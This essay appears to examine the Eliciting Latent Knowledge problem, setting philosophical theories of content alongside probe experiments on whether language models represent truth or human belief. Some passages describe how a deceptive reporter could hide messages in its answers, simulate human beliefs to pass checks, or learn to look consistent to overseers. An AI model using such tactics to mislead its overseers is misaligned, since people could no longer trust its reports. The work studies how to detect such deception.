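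The designers could remove the choice of phrasing and require the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter would then have to hide its message in which consistent story it told about the world. It might use details that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The designers can avoid questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, the observations also leave open whether it happened. The Alignment Research Center doubts that sending messages this way would always be practical for a reporter, so it gave prizes to proposals that would fail only if it were.

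Millikan's theory is fairly clear about what such messages mean. If "no" helps the auxiliary system because it matches the value of some signal in the predictor, then for that system "no" means that the signal has that value. The owner can still read the same "no" as an answer about the diamond. So adding a receiver can give a reporter's answers definite content, but that content will be what this receiver needs. Even an honest reporter's "no" might be about the predictor's states if the auxiliary system's only task was to guess them.

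A better task would require the auxiliary system to keep the diamond in the room. But someone has to judge whether it succeeded. If people judge by the video, the system counts as succeeding whenever they believe the diamond is there, and the answers are useful because they track B.

Some entrants reversed the strategy and penalised reporters whose internal states would help another model predict human behaviour. The kind of obfuscated human simulator that defeated the specificity penalty can avoid this one too. Others proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could answer questions about the world but no longer reveal the video. The Alignment Research Center replied that the most efficient compression might itself simulate a human, because it could discard whatever is meaningless to people. It wasn't sure such a compressor could run in a reasonable time, and expected the best practical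 one to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

### Why the answers are consistent

The strategy that most excited Christiano and colleagues is to look for the reason a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, so a good reporter's answers about the two times should usually agree. Running the predictor and reporter on many inputs can confirm this agreement but not explain it. An explanation might be that one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and is strongly connected to another that represents its presence at 11. The direct translator would be consistent because it reports this structure in the predictor.

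The human simulator would be consistent mainly because it searches for a consistent story about the video. The designers could therefore penalise reporters based on why their answers are consistent. They might prefer explanations that are short, or that rely on facts about the predictor rather than on the reporter's own reasoning. A reporter that works out what the designers expect and answers accordingly would do badly on the second criterion, even if its answers passed every check.

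A third possibility is to treat the explanation as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same world and that the reporter correctly matches the corresponding parts of their models. The designers find an explanation E and compare P(E | H) with the probability of finding E for a random reporter. Suppose the initial odds in favour of H are one to a million, and E turns up for half of all correct reporters but only one random reporter in a billion. The ratio of these probabilities is 500 million, which raises the odds to 500 to one. But if the explanation is that the reporter searches for consistent stories, we would expect consistency whether or not it matches the models correctly, so the odds should hardly change.

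Christiano and colleagues admit they can't say exactly what a reason is. It might be a chain of simple local relationships that together explain a larger one, or it might concern which parts of a computation are independent of others. Without a definition, designers can't add this preference to the loss.

Theories of content, such as Shea's, often rely on explanation too. Artiga's explanation-based teleosemantics does so in two steps. The first step, which is Millikan's, identifies all the features that an explanation of the receiver's success must mention. For the dragonfly, these include being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious. In the second step, the content is whichever of these features best explains why the others tend to occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the target is both small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is a mosquito.

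Artiga suggests judging explanations partly by how much they explain. Cystic fibrosis, for example, helps to explain both lung inflammation and infertility in people who have all three, but neither of these conditions explains the disease. He holds that such relations exist independently of anyone's interests, so the theory does not depend on an interpreter's choice. The theory also avoids Martínez's requirement that the content be a natural kind, which is hard to apply to properties such as being red.

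In the vault's training cases, the diamond's presence helps explain the video, the human's belief and the label. T would therefore be the best choice in the second step even if all of these passed the first.

| Candidate content of "yes" | Other candidates it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| The diamond is in the room (T) | The video, the belief and the label |
| The video shows a diamond | The belief and the label |
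| A human would believe the diamond is there (B) | The label |
| The label is "yes" | None |

This result is attractive because it treats the human simulator's "yes" about a hidden theft as a mistake. But the first step may remove T before the second can select it. If the only receiver is a training process that succeeds when answers match labels, then arguably the explanation needs to mention only the label. The theory also requires a receiver with the right kind of history, and Artiga offers the theory as a sufficient condition for content, not as a complete account of every representation.

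Artiga's second step explains why features of the world occur together, and in the training cases those features are the same for a translator and a simulator. The designers instead need to explain why a particular reporter's answers fit together, and that explanation can differ between the two reporters even when all their answers are the same. The designers could therefore accept that "yes" means T for both reporters and still penalise the simulator.

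### From reasons to explanations of networks

The Alignment Research Center has since centred its work on the question of what counts as an explanation. It once described its focus as combining mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, with formal verification, a set of methods for proving that programs behave as intended. It now describes its research as a search for formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour.

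*Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano's announcement of his return as the organisation's executive director, describes the current plan. Researchers would explain why a network does well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then use these predictions to define a better loss. For example, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In the vault example, it might show that a reporter gives correct answers only because it simulates people who could see what happened.

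*Returning to ARC* presents this plan as depending on two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation. If billiard balls in a simulation keep gathering on one side of the table, for instance, mathematicians can eventually work out why. Christiano thinks this is very likely to hold for neural networks too. The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, so a search like gradient descent could find explanations for what gradient descent has produced. He gives the second bet less than an even chance, and gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

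One argument for the second bet, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, compares the search for explanations with ordinary training. Networks trained by gradient descent manage to learn about the world, even though they can't store every separate fact, such as that apples fall and that pears fall, and must somehow discover when to replace such facts with a general theory. Someone who had doubted for this reason that they could learn much would have been wrong, and similar doubts about a search for explanations may be mistaken too. The comparison is encouraging, but the loss in ordinary training is easy to calculate, and nobody has yet shown how to score explanations of a large network equally well.

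So far, the research concerns much simpler systems. Researchers can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs, or by calculating from its weights how averages and other statistics change from layer to layer. The Alignment Research Center has developed calculation methods that compete with sampling on some problems, and has launched a contest to improve them for simple networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about diamonds or people, so good estimates of their outputs don't yet help anyone tell a translator from a simulator.

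A footnote to *Returning to ARC* retains the idea of rewarding a reporter for the right reasons. Christiano still believes that mechanistic explanations will help define losses in terms of what causes the regularities people observe. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

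## Whether a training strategy can be a criterion of content

Suppose researchers found a way to reward a reporter for being right for the right reasons. They could make three different claims about this strategy. The causal claim is that using it produces a reporter whose "yes" means T. The evidential claim is that a reporter's success by the strategy's standard is a reason to believe that its "yes" means T. The constitutive claim is that a reporter's "yes" meaning T consists in its success by that standard and nothing else. The strategy would be a criterion of content, as Neander's and Millikan's theories are meant to be, only if the constitutive claim were true.

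Christiano and colleagues mainly need something like the causal reading, because they want a procedure that leads to honest answers. They come close to the evidential reading in an appendix, where they describe a solution to ELK as a kind of "certificate" that an answer is good. They suggest that if a reporter is the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well, this is evidence that its answer to a further question is good too. Their argument does not depend on the constitutive reading.

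### One strategy on three readings

The strategy in their example is to choose the fastest reporter that matches the labels. We can assume for now that a direct translator's "yes" means T and a human simulator's means B, as something like Neander's theory would imply.

A training strategy can cause the right result without being evidence of it. Suppose the designers train reporters from 100 random starting points. Without a penalty on computation time, 50 runs would end in a translator and 50 in a simulator. The penalty turns 20 of the simulators into translators, but also 20 of the translators into simulators, because from some starting points the easiest way to save time is to simulate. The penalty caused the right result in 20 runs. But 50 runs still end in a translator and 50 in a simulator, so someone who knows only that the designers used the penalty has no more reason to expect a translator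 than a simulator.

A reporter's speed can also be evidence without being a cause. The designers might train the reporter without the penalty and time it afterwards. If nine in ten translators are fast but only one in ten simulators is, a fast result turns even odds into nine to one in favour of T. The timing played no part in producing the reporter, and speed does not make "yes" mean T, since some simulators are fast too.

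Finally, suppose "yes" means T if and only if the reporter is the fastest one that matches the labels. The constitutive reading would then be true, but the strategy would not help anyone produce or recognise the content. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps and would hardly ever arrive at the fastest reporter, and nobody could check whether a given reporter was the fastest. Similarly, having 79 protons in each nucleus makes a metal gold, but this fact was no use to people who could not count protons.

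A counterexample affects the three readings differently. A single possible failure refutes the claim that a strategy always produces the right reporter. The evidential reading can survive if such failures are rare, and the constitutive reading can survive even if they are common. In a counterexample, a reporter matches every label, does well on the penalty and then says "yes" about a hidden theft. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that this "yes" means T and is false. Theories of content have to allow for error, so a strategy could be a correct criterion of content and still produce a reporter that fails to reveal the theft.

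### Identical reporters with different histories

The case of the two laboratories with identical human simulators tests the constitutive reading. One laboratory had asked its simulator about the diamond, and the other had asked about what people would believe. On a theory where content depends on history, a "yes" after a hidden theft might therefore mean T in the first laboratory and B in the second.

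Such duplicates are easy to make. The second laboratory could copy the first one's simulator and train it on another 10,000 cases, many of them fakes, with labels for what viewers believe. If the copy already answered all of them correctly, the training would change none of its weights. On Garson's proposal, though, retaining the copy in this way can count as selection for tracking B. If someone then mixed up the files, nobody could tell from the weights which was which. For the purposes of ELK, the verdict on both must be the same, that the owner should use neither.

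The same holds for good reporters. A translator whose weights came about by chance would serve the owner as well as a trained one with the same weights, if both read the same predictor. But with a million weights of 16 bits each, the chance of drawing a particular set at random is one in 2 to the power of 16 million. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, thinks that such improbability partly explains why people feel sure that Swampman, Davidson's accidental duplicate, has thoughts. Something that looks and behaves like a duck is nearly always a duck, but only because perfect imitations are so rare.

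Lalor also explains why historical theories deny that Swampman's states have content. Suppose a clot blocks an artery in Lalor's heart, and at that moment an exact double appears, clutching its chest. On these theories, something has gone wrong with Lalor but not with the double, because no process ever gave the double's heart the function of pumping blood. Content requires standards of correctness, which on these theories also depend on a history, so states without a history have no content. By this reasoning, the translator with accidental weights could not even be wrong about the diamond.

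Lalor accepts that content needs such standards but argues that a duplicate can acquire them quickly. In his example, Swampman appears just as Lalor is about to shoo away a fly, and both begin to wave a hand. Swampman will soon stop if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, his eyes follow it and he keeps waving. Lalor holds that the states controlling this behaviour are by then about the fly. On his view, content depends on whether the structures that produce the states persist for the right kind of causal reason, and evolution is only one source of such reasons.

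This helps the accidental translator less than it helps Swampman, since the diamond cannot cause a network with fixed weights to continue or withdraw its answer. The owner could provide a causal reason for the reporter to continue by keeping it because it works, but its content might then depend on how the owner checks. An owner who inspects the diamond by hand every month keeps the reporter because the diamond is there, while one who only watches the video keeps it because the diamond seems to be there. Identical reporters in neighbouring vaults might so come to mean T and B respectively.

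A constitutive reading could avoid the problem by ignoring history. Whether a reporter is the fastest one that matches the labels depends on its weights and the labels, not on where the weights came from, so duplicates would always have the same content. Fodor's theory also treats duplicates alike, because it relies on how a state's present causes depend on one another. But treating duplicates alike isn't enough for ELK, because if the fastest reporter is a human simulator, the speed criterion implies that it and its duplicate both mean T, and they still fail to report the theft.

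### Human judgment as the arbiter

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible predictor, the builder says which reporter the strategy should produce for it, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the strategy would still work.

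People decide without a formal rule whether the breaker has found a real counterexample. Christiano and colleagues write that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", and they don't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it. They therefore judge what a system knows, and so what some of its states are about, before they have a criterion for either. Fodor does much the same when he expects his readers to agree that a student who takes a fox for a dog has made a mistake.

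This does not make the human simulator right by definition, because the person who judges a counterexample knows more than the person in condition B, who has seen only the video and the actions. The judge also knows that the robber took the diamond, because the breaker's story includes the theft. A reporter that simulated this judge would answer correctly about every hidden theft, but the designers can't train one on the judge's answers, because nobody knows the whole story when the vault is real.

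Some of the judgments concern reference more directly. Christiano and colleagues leave questions about miasma to philosophy rather than machine learning, but they have a view about the right answers. If ten people fall ill after a party and people can explain this only by miasma, the system should report that miasma was present, although it has the information that a virus was the cause. If someone poisoned all ten, the system should not report miasma, even if people would blame it. On this view, "miasma" refers to whatever real thing usually produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. Martínez's account of the frog relies on a similar idea.

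Making such judgments without a definition is not a fault in itself. Someone can refute the claim that all swans are white without defining "swan", as long as the black bird they point to is clearly a swan. Christiano and colleagues say that their approach spares them "thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge". They expect some of these questions to come up eventually, but think it is hard to predict what we would want from a solution before looking at a concrete situation that needs one.

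The opposing view is that designers can't aim at something they haven't defined. This is most persuasive when the predictor is wrong. Suppose a predictor correctly represents 90 out of 100 hidden thefts. A reporter that only passes on the predictor's picture reports those 90. Another reporter does some science of its own and reports 95. The owner would prefer the second reporter, but it contradicts the predictor in five cases, so it no longer reports what the predictor believes. Researchers who don't say which reporter they want may be working on different problems.

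This hardly matters for refuting a strategy, because the counterexamples are cases in which the predictor is right, but it matters more for showing that a strategy succeeds. The formal statement of the problem requires that the system never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. One clear failure refutes the claim that a strategy meets this requirement, but establishing the claim requires judging every case, including those in which it is unclear what the system knows.

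Christiano and colleagues would count it as significant progress if people could even debate whether a system really knew something. They also think that a strategy with no unambiguous failures may be good enough for deploying AI systems safely. Whether it is good enough depends on why nobody can find an unambiguous failure. There may be no failures, or the remaining ones may be too complicated for anyone to judge. Their work therefore supports beginning research without a definition of knowledge more strongly than it supports ending research without one.

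### Criteria as training targets

Evidence about a reporter can lose its value once training rewards the reporter for producing it. Suppose that 99 per cent of translators and 1 per cent of human simulators pass a consistency check they were not trained to pass. A pass then turns even odds into 99 to one in favour of a translator. If the designers train reporters to pass the check, a bad reporter has to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply", as Christiano and colleagues put it. If 95 per cent of simulators learn to do so, and translators still pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass moves even odds only to about 1.04 to one.

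A condition that constitutes content doesn't have this weakness. If a reporter meets the condition that makes "yes" mean T, its "yes" means T, however strongly training selects for meeting that condition. Similarly, anyone who makes metal with 79 protons in each nucleus has made gold, whereas metal made to look like gold may be something else.

Designers can train a reporter only on what they can measure. Fodor's condition for content concerns how laws depend on one another, and Shea's concerns what explains a system's success. A loss would contain only an estimate of whether such a condition is met, so training could favor a reporter that scores well on the estimate without meeting the condition. Historical conditions raise a further problem, because training can't change a reporter's past. It can only add to it, by selecting for whatever the loss measures.

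Even a perfect measure of content would be an incomplete training target, because a reporter whose "yes" means T can still say "yes" after a theft. The designers would also have to reward accuracy, which would again require correct labels.

The designers could instead leave a criterion out of training and use it only to test finished reporters. But they would have to avoid training new reporters repeatedly until one passed. If each simulator has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing and the designers train 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If the designers then pick that one, they have selected a simulator for meeting the criterion, as gradient descent might have done if the criterion had been part of training.

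### Living with more than one content

All of this assumes that "yes" has a single content for a criterion to identify. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some representations have several contents. His evidence comes from the debate about the frog, in which philosophers disagree even about which content a correct theory should assign and so have no shared benchmark. He suggests that each side has found a real standard that applies to the frog's state, and that they disagree only about which one to call the content.

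Disagreement alone would be weak evidence for this, but Bergman's explanation also fits the narrow range of the disagreement. Nobody proposes, for example, that the frog represents distant helicopters. Bergman contrasts the frog's case with a problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that any future use of a word agrees with its past uses under some rule. If only past use fixed meaning, no future use would be ruled out, and words could not mean anything. The indeterminacy in the frog's case is limited because each candidate content has to help explain why the frog's ancestors succeeded. A sentence with the same indeterminacy would still be useful, since a talking frog that heard it could decide what to do.

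The reporter's training cases alone leave its content open in a way closer to Kripke's, since the number of rules that fit them grows with every further condition. Narrowing these rules to T and B already requires a theory that excludes the others.

Bergman doesn't expect human beliefs to be indeterminate like this. A frog could learn to ignore specks that follow the pop of an air gun. If its internal state means only "small, dark, moving thing", the frog now fails to register things that it should, although it has become better at finding food. It seems more sensible to say that the state meant "fly" all along. More generally, if many kinds of evidence can produce a state, no single trigger can be its content, and if the state can also contribute to many kinds of action, no single action determines its content either. Its content is then the condition that matters to all its uses. Bergman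 calls this argument impressionistic. If it works, a theft signal that the predictor uses in many different forecasts should have a more definite content than the state behind the reporter's "yes", which is used only to produce that answer.

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman sets two conditions for a theory that allows indeterminate contents. The theory must account for the contents that people ordinarily assign (extensional adequacy), and contents must still play three roles (theoretical adequacy). They must provide a standard for error, make sense of the behaviour that a representation produces, and be conditions that the representation indicates by making them more probable. Several contents can share these roles if they complement one another, as "speck" and "insect" do, but "insect" and "no insect" could not share them because no state makes both more probable.

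In the same paper he gives up the comparison with vagueness. If "tall" had many contents, each an exact minimum height, the list would have to end at some precise height, and "tall" doesn't seem to have such a limit. But each of the frog's contents definitely meets the theory's conditions. So when the frog snaps at a pellet, we can say its state is correct in one respect and incorrect in another, instead of saying there is no fact about whether it is correct.

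T and B both meet Bergman's conditions well. Suppose the vault's AI system considers 1,000 plans. Sixty keep the diamond safe, 40 hide a theft, and 900 lose the diamond in plain view. The human simulator says "yes" to 100 of them, which raises the probability of T from 6 to 60 per cent and that of B from 10 to 100 per cent. "Yes" indicates B better than T, but T makes better sense of the owner's decision to approve a plan. Either could be a standard for error. Extensional adequacy is easy to meet, because people have no settled practice of assigning contents to the internal states of reporters. Bergman's conditions would not be a reason to reject a theory that gave the simulator's "yes" both contents.

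The owner can't accept the simulator so easily. The contents proposed for the frog's state differ only when a pellet goes by, which is rare, but T and B differ on 40 of the 100 plans the simulator endorses. If the AI system searches for the plan with the most reassuring video, it may choose one of those 40 every time.

Christiano and colleagues tolerate some unclear answers too, but in a different kind of case. In one example, tiny robots in Bob's brain influence his behaviour. When Alice asks him for a random number and he says "7", they would let a reporter attribute the answer to randomness, because people expect no further explanation. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine in his brain makes him say "Paris", reporting that he learned the answer at school would be clearly wrong. They think they can ignore borderline cases because, if it becomes unclear whether people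 are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

In a hidden theft, the diamond is clearly gone and a viewer would clearly believe that it is there, so the case is not borderline. The owner could accept a direct translator whose "yes" was indeterminate between the diamond and the predictor's signal for it, because that answer would still change when the predictor registered the theft.

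## Experiments that separate truth from human belief

The vault's predictor is imaginary, but researchers can already search real language models for an internal signal of whether a claim is true. Their usual tool is a **probe**, a small classifier that takes only a network's internal activations as input. To build a probe for truth, they run a language model on many true and false sentences, record the activations, and train the probe to separate the two groups. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

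A probe is a very simple reporter, and it has the same problem as the reporter in the vault example. Researchers can train it only on claims they are sure about, such as "Paris is in France", and people believe nearly all of the true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe with high accuracy on such data might be tracking what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. For a sentence, T is the condition that it is true, and B is the condition that people would believe it.

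A probe of a language model could also track the speaker's view, rather than truth or common belief. The model learns to continue what someone has written, and signals about what that person would say help it do so. Finding out which of the three a probe tracks requires cases in which they differ. For example, truth and common belief differ if most people wrongly believe that red makes bulls angry.

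| Sentence and speaker | True | Most people believe it | The speaker would say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", a geography teacher | yes | yes | yes |
| "Red makes bulls angry", someone who shares the common view | no | yes | yes |
| "Red makes bulls angry", a zoologist | no | yes | no |
| "The Sun orbits the Earth", Aristotle | no | no | yes |

The sentence about bulls separates truth from common belief, which is the difference that matters in the vault. Most of the experiments so far use cases like Aristotle's sentence, which only separates the speaker's view from truth and common belief.

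### Probes trained without labels

If human labels are the problem, one could try to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. The language model reads each claim twice, once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

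The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises setting both near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method did better on ten varied datasets than asking the model directly.

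This loss doesn't refer to truth, though, so a probe that gives 1 to whatever some person believes and 0 to its opposite also has a loss of zero. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that when the prompt described a character's opinion, the method could sort statements by whether they matched that opinion rather than by whether they were correct. To study such cases, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly for one named person. A probe on these models can follow either the right answer or the answer that person gets. This tests truth against an answer that depends on who is present, but not against common belief, because the researchers invented the errors.

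Canavan and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods changed by at most 5 points, and when they changed its tense, by at most 2. Someone's agreement is apparently a more prominent feature for the model than punctuation or tense, so methods are more likely to detect it instead of truth.

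They also used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, each with an accuracy rating and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy ratings. Because the accuracy ratings were themselves human judgments, a method that matched them well might have been predicting the fact-checkers' opinions.

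### Misconceptions and mistaken annotators

Two experiments by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, come closer to the vault, because people in general, or the people supplying labels, are often wrong in them. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set a score

U = α · P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. The researchers then train the model on the labels with the best score they can find.

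One experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, mostly about common misconceptions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did as well after training on its own labels as after training on the correct answers, while one with 8 billion did somewhat worse with its own labels. This counts against the hypothesis that the labels follow popular belief, since popular answers to these questions are often wrong. But the answer key records what its writers believed, and *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for false statements by language models, notes that some of the key's answers are wrong or outdated. A model that tracked the beliefs of well-informed people would also do well, so the experiment excludes B but not B₁, in the terms used for the vault's operators.

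In the other experiment, the model saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The bloggers' self-reported gender was the ground truth. Five annotators, who had only the text, were right on 60 per cent of 100 test pairs and 53.8 per cent of 48 training pairs. The algorithm's accuracy was 80 per cent, as high as that of a model trained on the self-reports. It must therefore have disagreed with the annotators on at least a fifth of the pairs, so it was not just simulating them. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels gave worse results.

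This is the clearest case of a method that tracked T rather than the beliefs of the people who would otherwise have supplied the labels. The task was still much easier than the vault, because the bloggers knew the answers and nobody had altered their posts to mislead a reader. Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected their algorithm to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing. It finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and "the diamond is really there" might not be more prominent than "the diamond seems to be there".

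A third task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The algorithm beat training on labels from single annotators, but the correct answer was defined as the majority vote of four people. The result can therefore show that the method avoids the errors of individual annotators, but not that it avoids errors most people share.

### Speakers, roles and users

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from the speaker's view. They had language models play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. They mainly compared false statements that a character of the period would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements that the character would have rejected. There were 120 statements of each type for each character. One AI model wrote the statements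 and another checked them against present-day knowledge.

The researchers trained their probe on 1,600 ordinary true and false sentences and set its scale so that false sentences averaged 0 and true ones 1. After they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on answers in character, the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would believe rose by only 0.05. The model spoke as the character but defended these claims only 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A separate probe for what the character would accept was almost perpendicular to the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003. The truth probe was therefore not simply detecting what the speaker would say.

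But nobody today believes in the aether either, so a probe that tracked what educated people now believe would have given the same results throughout. We learn a lot from the experiment about Aristotle's sentence, but nothing about the one on bulls.

More intensive training did change the probe's scores. A method called Open Character Training, which also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised the score of the character's false beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. *Believe It or Not* (2025) similarly found that when researchers implanted false facts in a model, truth probes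 tended to classify them as true in multiple-choice questions.

These shifts show that the probes can track something other than the facts, since training a model doesn't change history. This isn't necessarily a failure for ELK, because a direct translator reports the system's own view of the world, including its mistakes. But the probes would also shift this way if they tracked what the model's recent training texts assert.

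In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that separate true from false statements. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on two datasets designed to separate truth from what a user believes or expects.

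The first of these sets concerned flattery. The model answered a science question, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched, the researchers counted its new answer as a lie, even if its first answer was wrong, because they wanted to measure honesty rather than accuracy. Probes trained on the other domains detected these lies better before the developers turned the model into a chatbot. For the largest Llama model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62. This would fit the claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects representations towards human beliefs, but it could equally mean that the chatbot represents flattery separately from other falsehoods.

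In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe that followed only truth would score near 0 on these labels and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score near 0.5 fits neither.

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did well on each, which they take as evidence of a general direction for truth. But the training labels counted true statements as lies when the model was pretending to be dishonest, and statements about Frodo as true when the subject was fiction. For ethics, the labels followed what people generally recognise as right, so T and B could hardly differ there. All these labels may reflect whether a statement is appropriate in its context.

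A related difficulty appears when a model gives in to an insistent user. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained one probe to detect when a model gave in to a false claim and another to detect when it adopted a user's opinion. In a Gemma model, the probe for false claims also detected adopted opinions, with an AUROC of 0.91. The opinions had no agreed truth value, so the probe can't have been detecting only the falsity of what the user said. In a Llama model, the AUROC was only 0.61. A separate model, GPT-5, labeled whether each reply gave in, and a human checker agreed with 88% of the labels.

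In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answers and applied it unchanged after the user had replied. The probe's output moved with the answer that the model kept, although the facts had stayed the same. "The answer the model will stand by" is therefore another rival to T, and the design of some tests prevents them from excluding it. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The researchers sampled five replies to each question and dropped every question on which the assistant disagreed with the known facts. This is a sensible way to study lies, but on the remaining questions the assistant's usual answer always matches the truth.

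### Reports about the network itself

Questions about a network's internal states have an advantage over questions about the world, because researchers can measure the answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a fixed copy of a language model: which inputs activate a given internal feature, how replacing an activation changes the output, and how removing part of the input changes the output.

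For the last two, the ground truth was the result of an intervention. The researchers might run a model on "Paris is the capital of", insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and record the new output. People's beliefs about the network don't affect this result, so a reporter that predicted what people would expect would be penalized whenever people were wrong. This rules out B completely, but only for questions that the vault's owner does not want to ask.

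Describing a feature is more like translation, and it raises the same problem. The researchers took their labels from an automated procedure in which another model simulates how a feature would respond to various texts if a proposed description were right. The procedure keeps the description whose simulated responses correlate best with the real ones. In the owner's 1,000 cases, "the diamond is there" and "the diamond looks as if it is there" would correlate equally well with any feature of the predictor, so the reporter would learn whichever description the procedure happened to choose.

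Llama models explained their own features somewhat better than other models did. On held-out features, an AI judge gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 76 out of 100 for explaining itself, compared with 70 for a Qwen model of similar size and 58.5 for a method that copied the description of the most similar known feature. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the architecture makes this advantage expected, because a model already works in its own representational format, while another model has to learn it. This matters little for ELK, since a reporter may be useful even if it doesn't introspect.

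A more serious worry is that a reporter might answer without using the states it is supposed to describe. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models that put another network's activations into words may need training on the same data as that network, which suggests that they sometimes rely on their own knowledge instead of the activations. Such a reporter resembles the human simulator, with the reporter's knowledge in place of the human's. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter standard than a verbal description. It trains a model to report the numerical activation of, say, a particular neuron at a particular word, and compares the report with the recorded value. A number is less ambiguous than a description, but the reader has to work out what the activation means.

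### Which criteria could tell T from B

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. They don't expect any single criterion to be sufficient, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. They recommend testing this with well-settled facts, which mostly leaves out the cases that would separate T from B. TruthfulQA is informative, though, because it includes settled facts that many people get wrong. Such facts can rule out that the state tracks popular belief, but not that it tracks expert belief.

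**Coherence** requires the state to obey logic and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Some probes have already failed this requirement. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the data included negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a model's early layers, the direction that best separates true from false sentences reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A direction that works for both kinds of sentence becomes dominant only in the middle layers.

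Testing for coherence can also expose a probe that tracks majority opinion. Suppose one person believes that the camera works and the guard is awake, another believes only that the camera works, and a third believes only that the guard is awake. A majority believes each claim, but only one person in three believes both, so such a probe would classify each claim as true and their conjunction as false. But B concerns a single viewer, whose beliefs may be coherent, so the test may not expose a probe that tracks B. Coherent beliefs can still be false. For example, the annotators who guessed the bloggers' gender never contradicted themselves but were wrong about 40 per cent of the test pairs.

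**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. This helps exclude features that accompany truth in only one domain. It does little to exclude B, because people have beliefs about cities, numbers and diamonds alike, so a signal for human belief could be as uniform as one for truth.

**Use** requires the model to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when producing its output. Researchers can test this by changing the state. In one test that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers ask a model whether a sentence is true, push its activations along the supposed truth direction, and see whether the answer changes. A signal for human belief could also pass this test, since it would be useful for answering the question.

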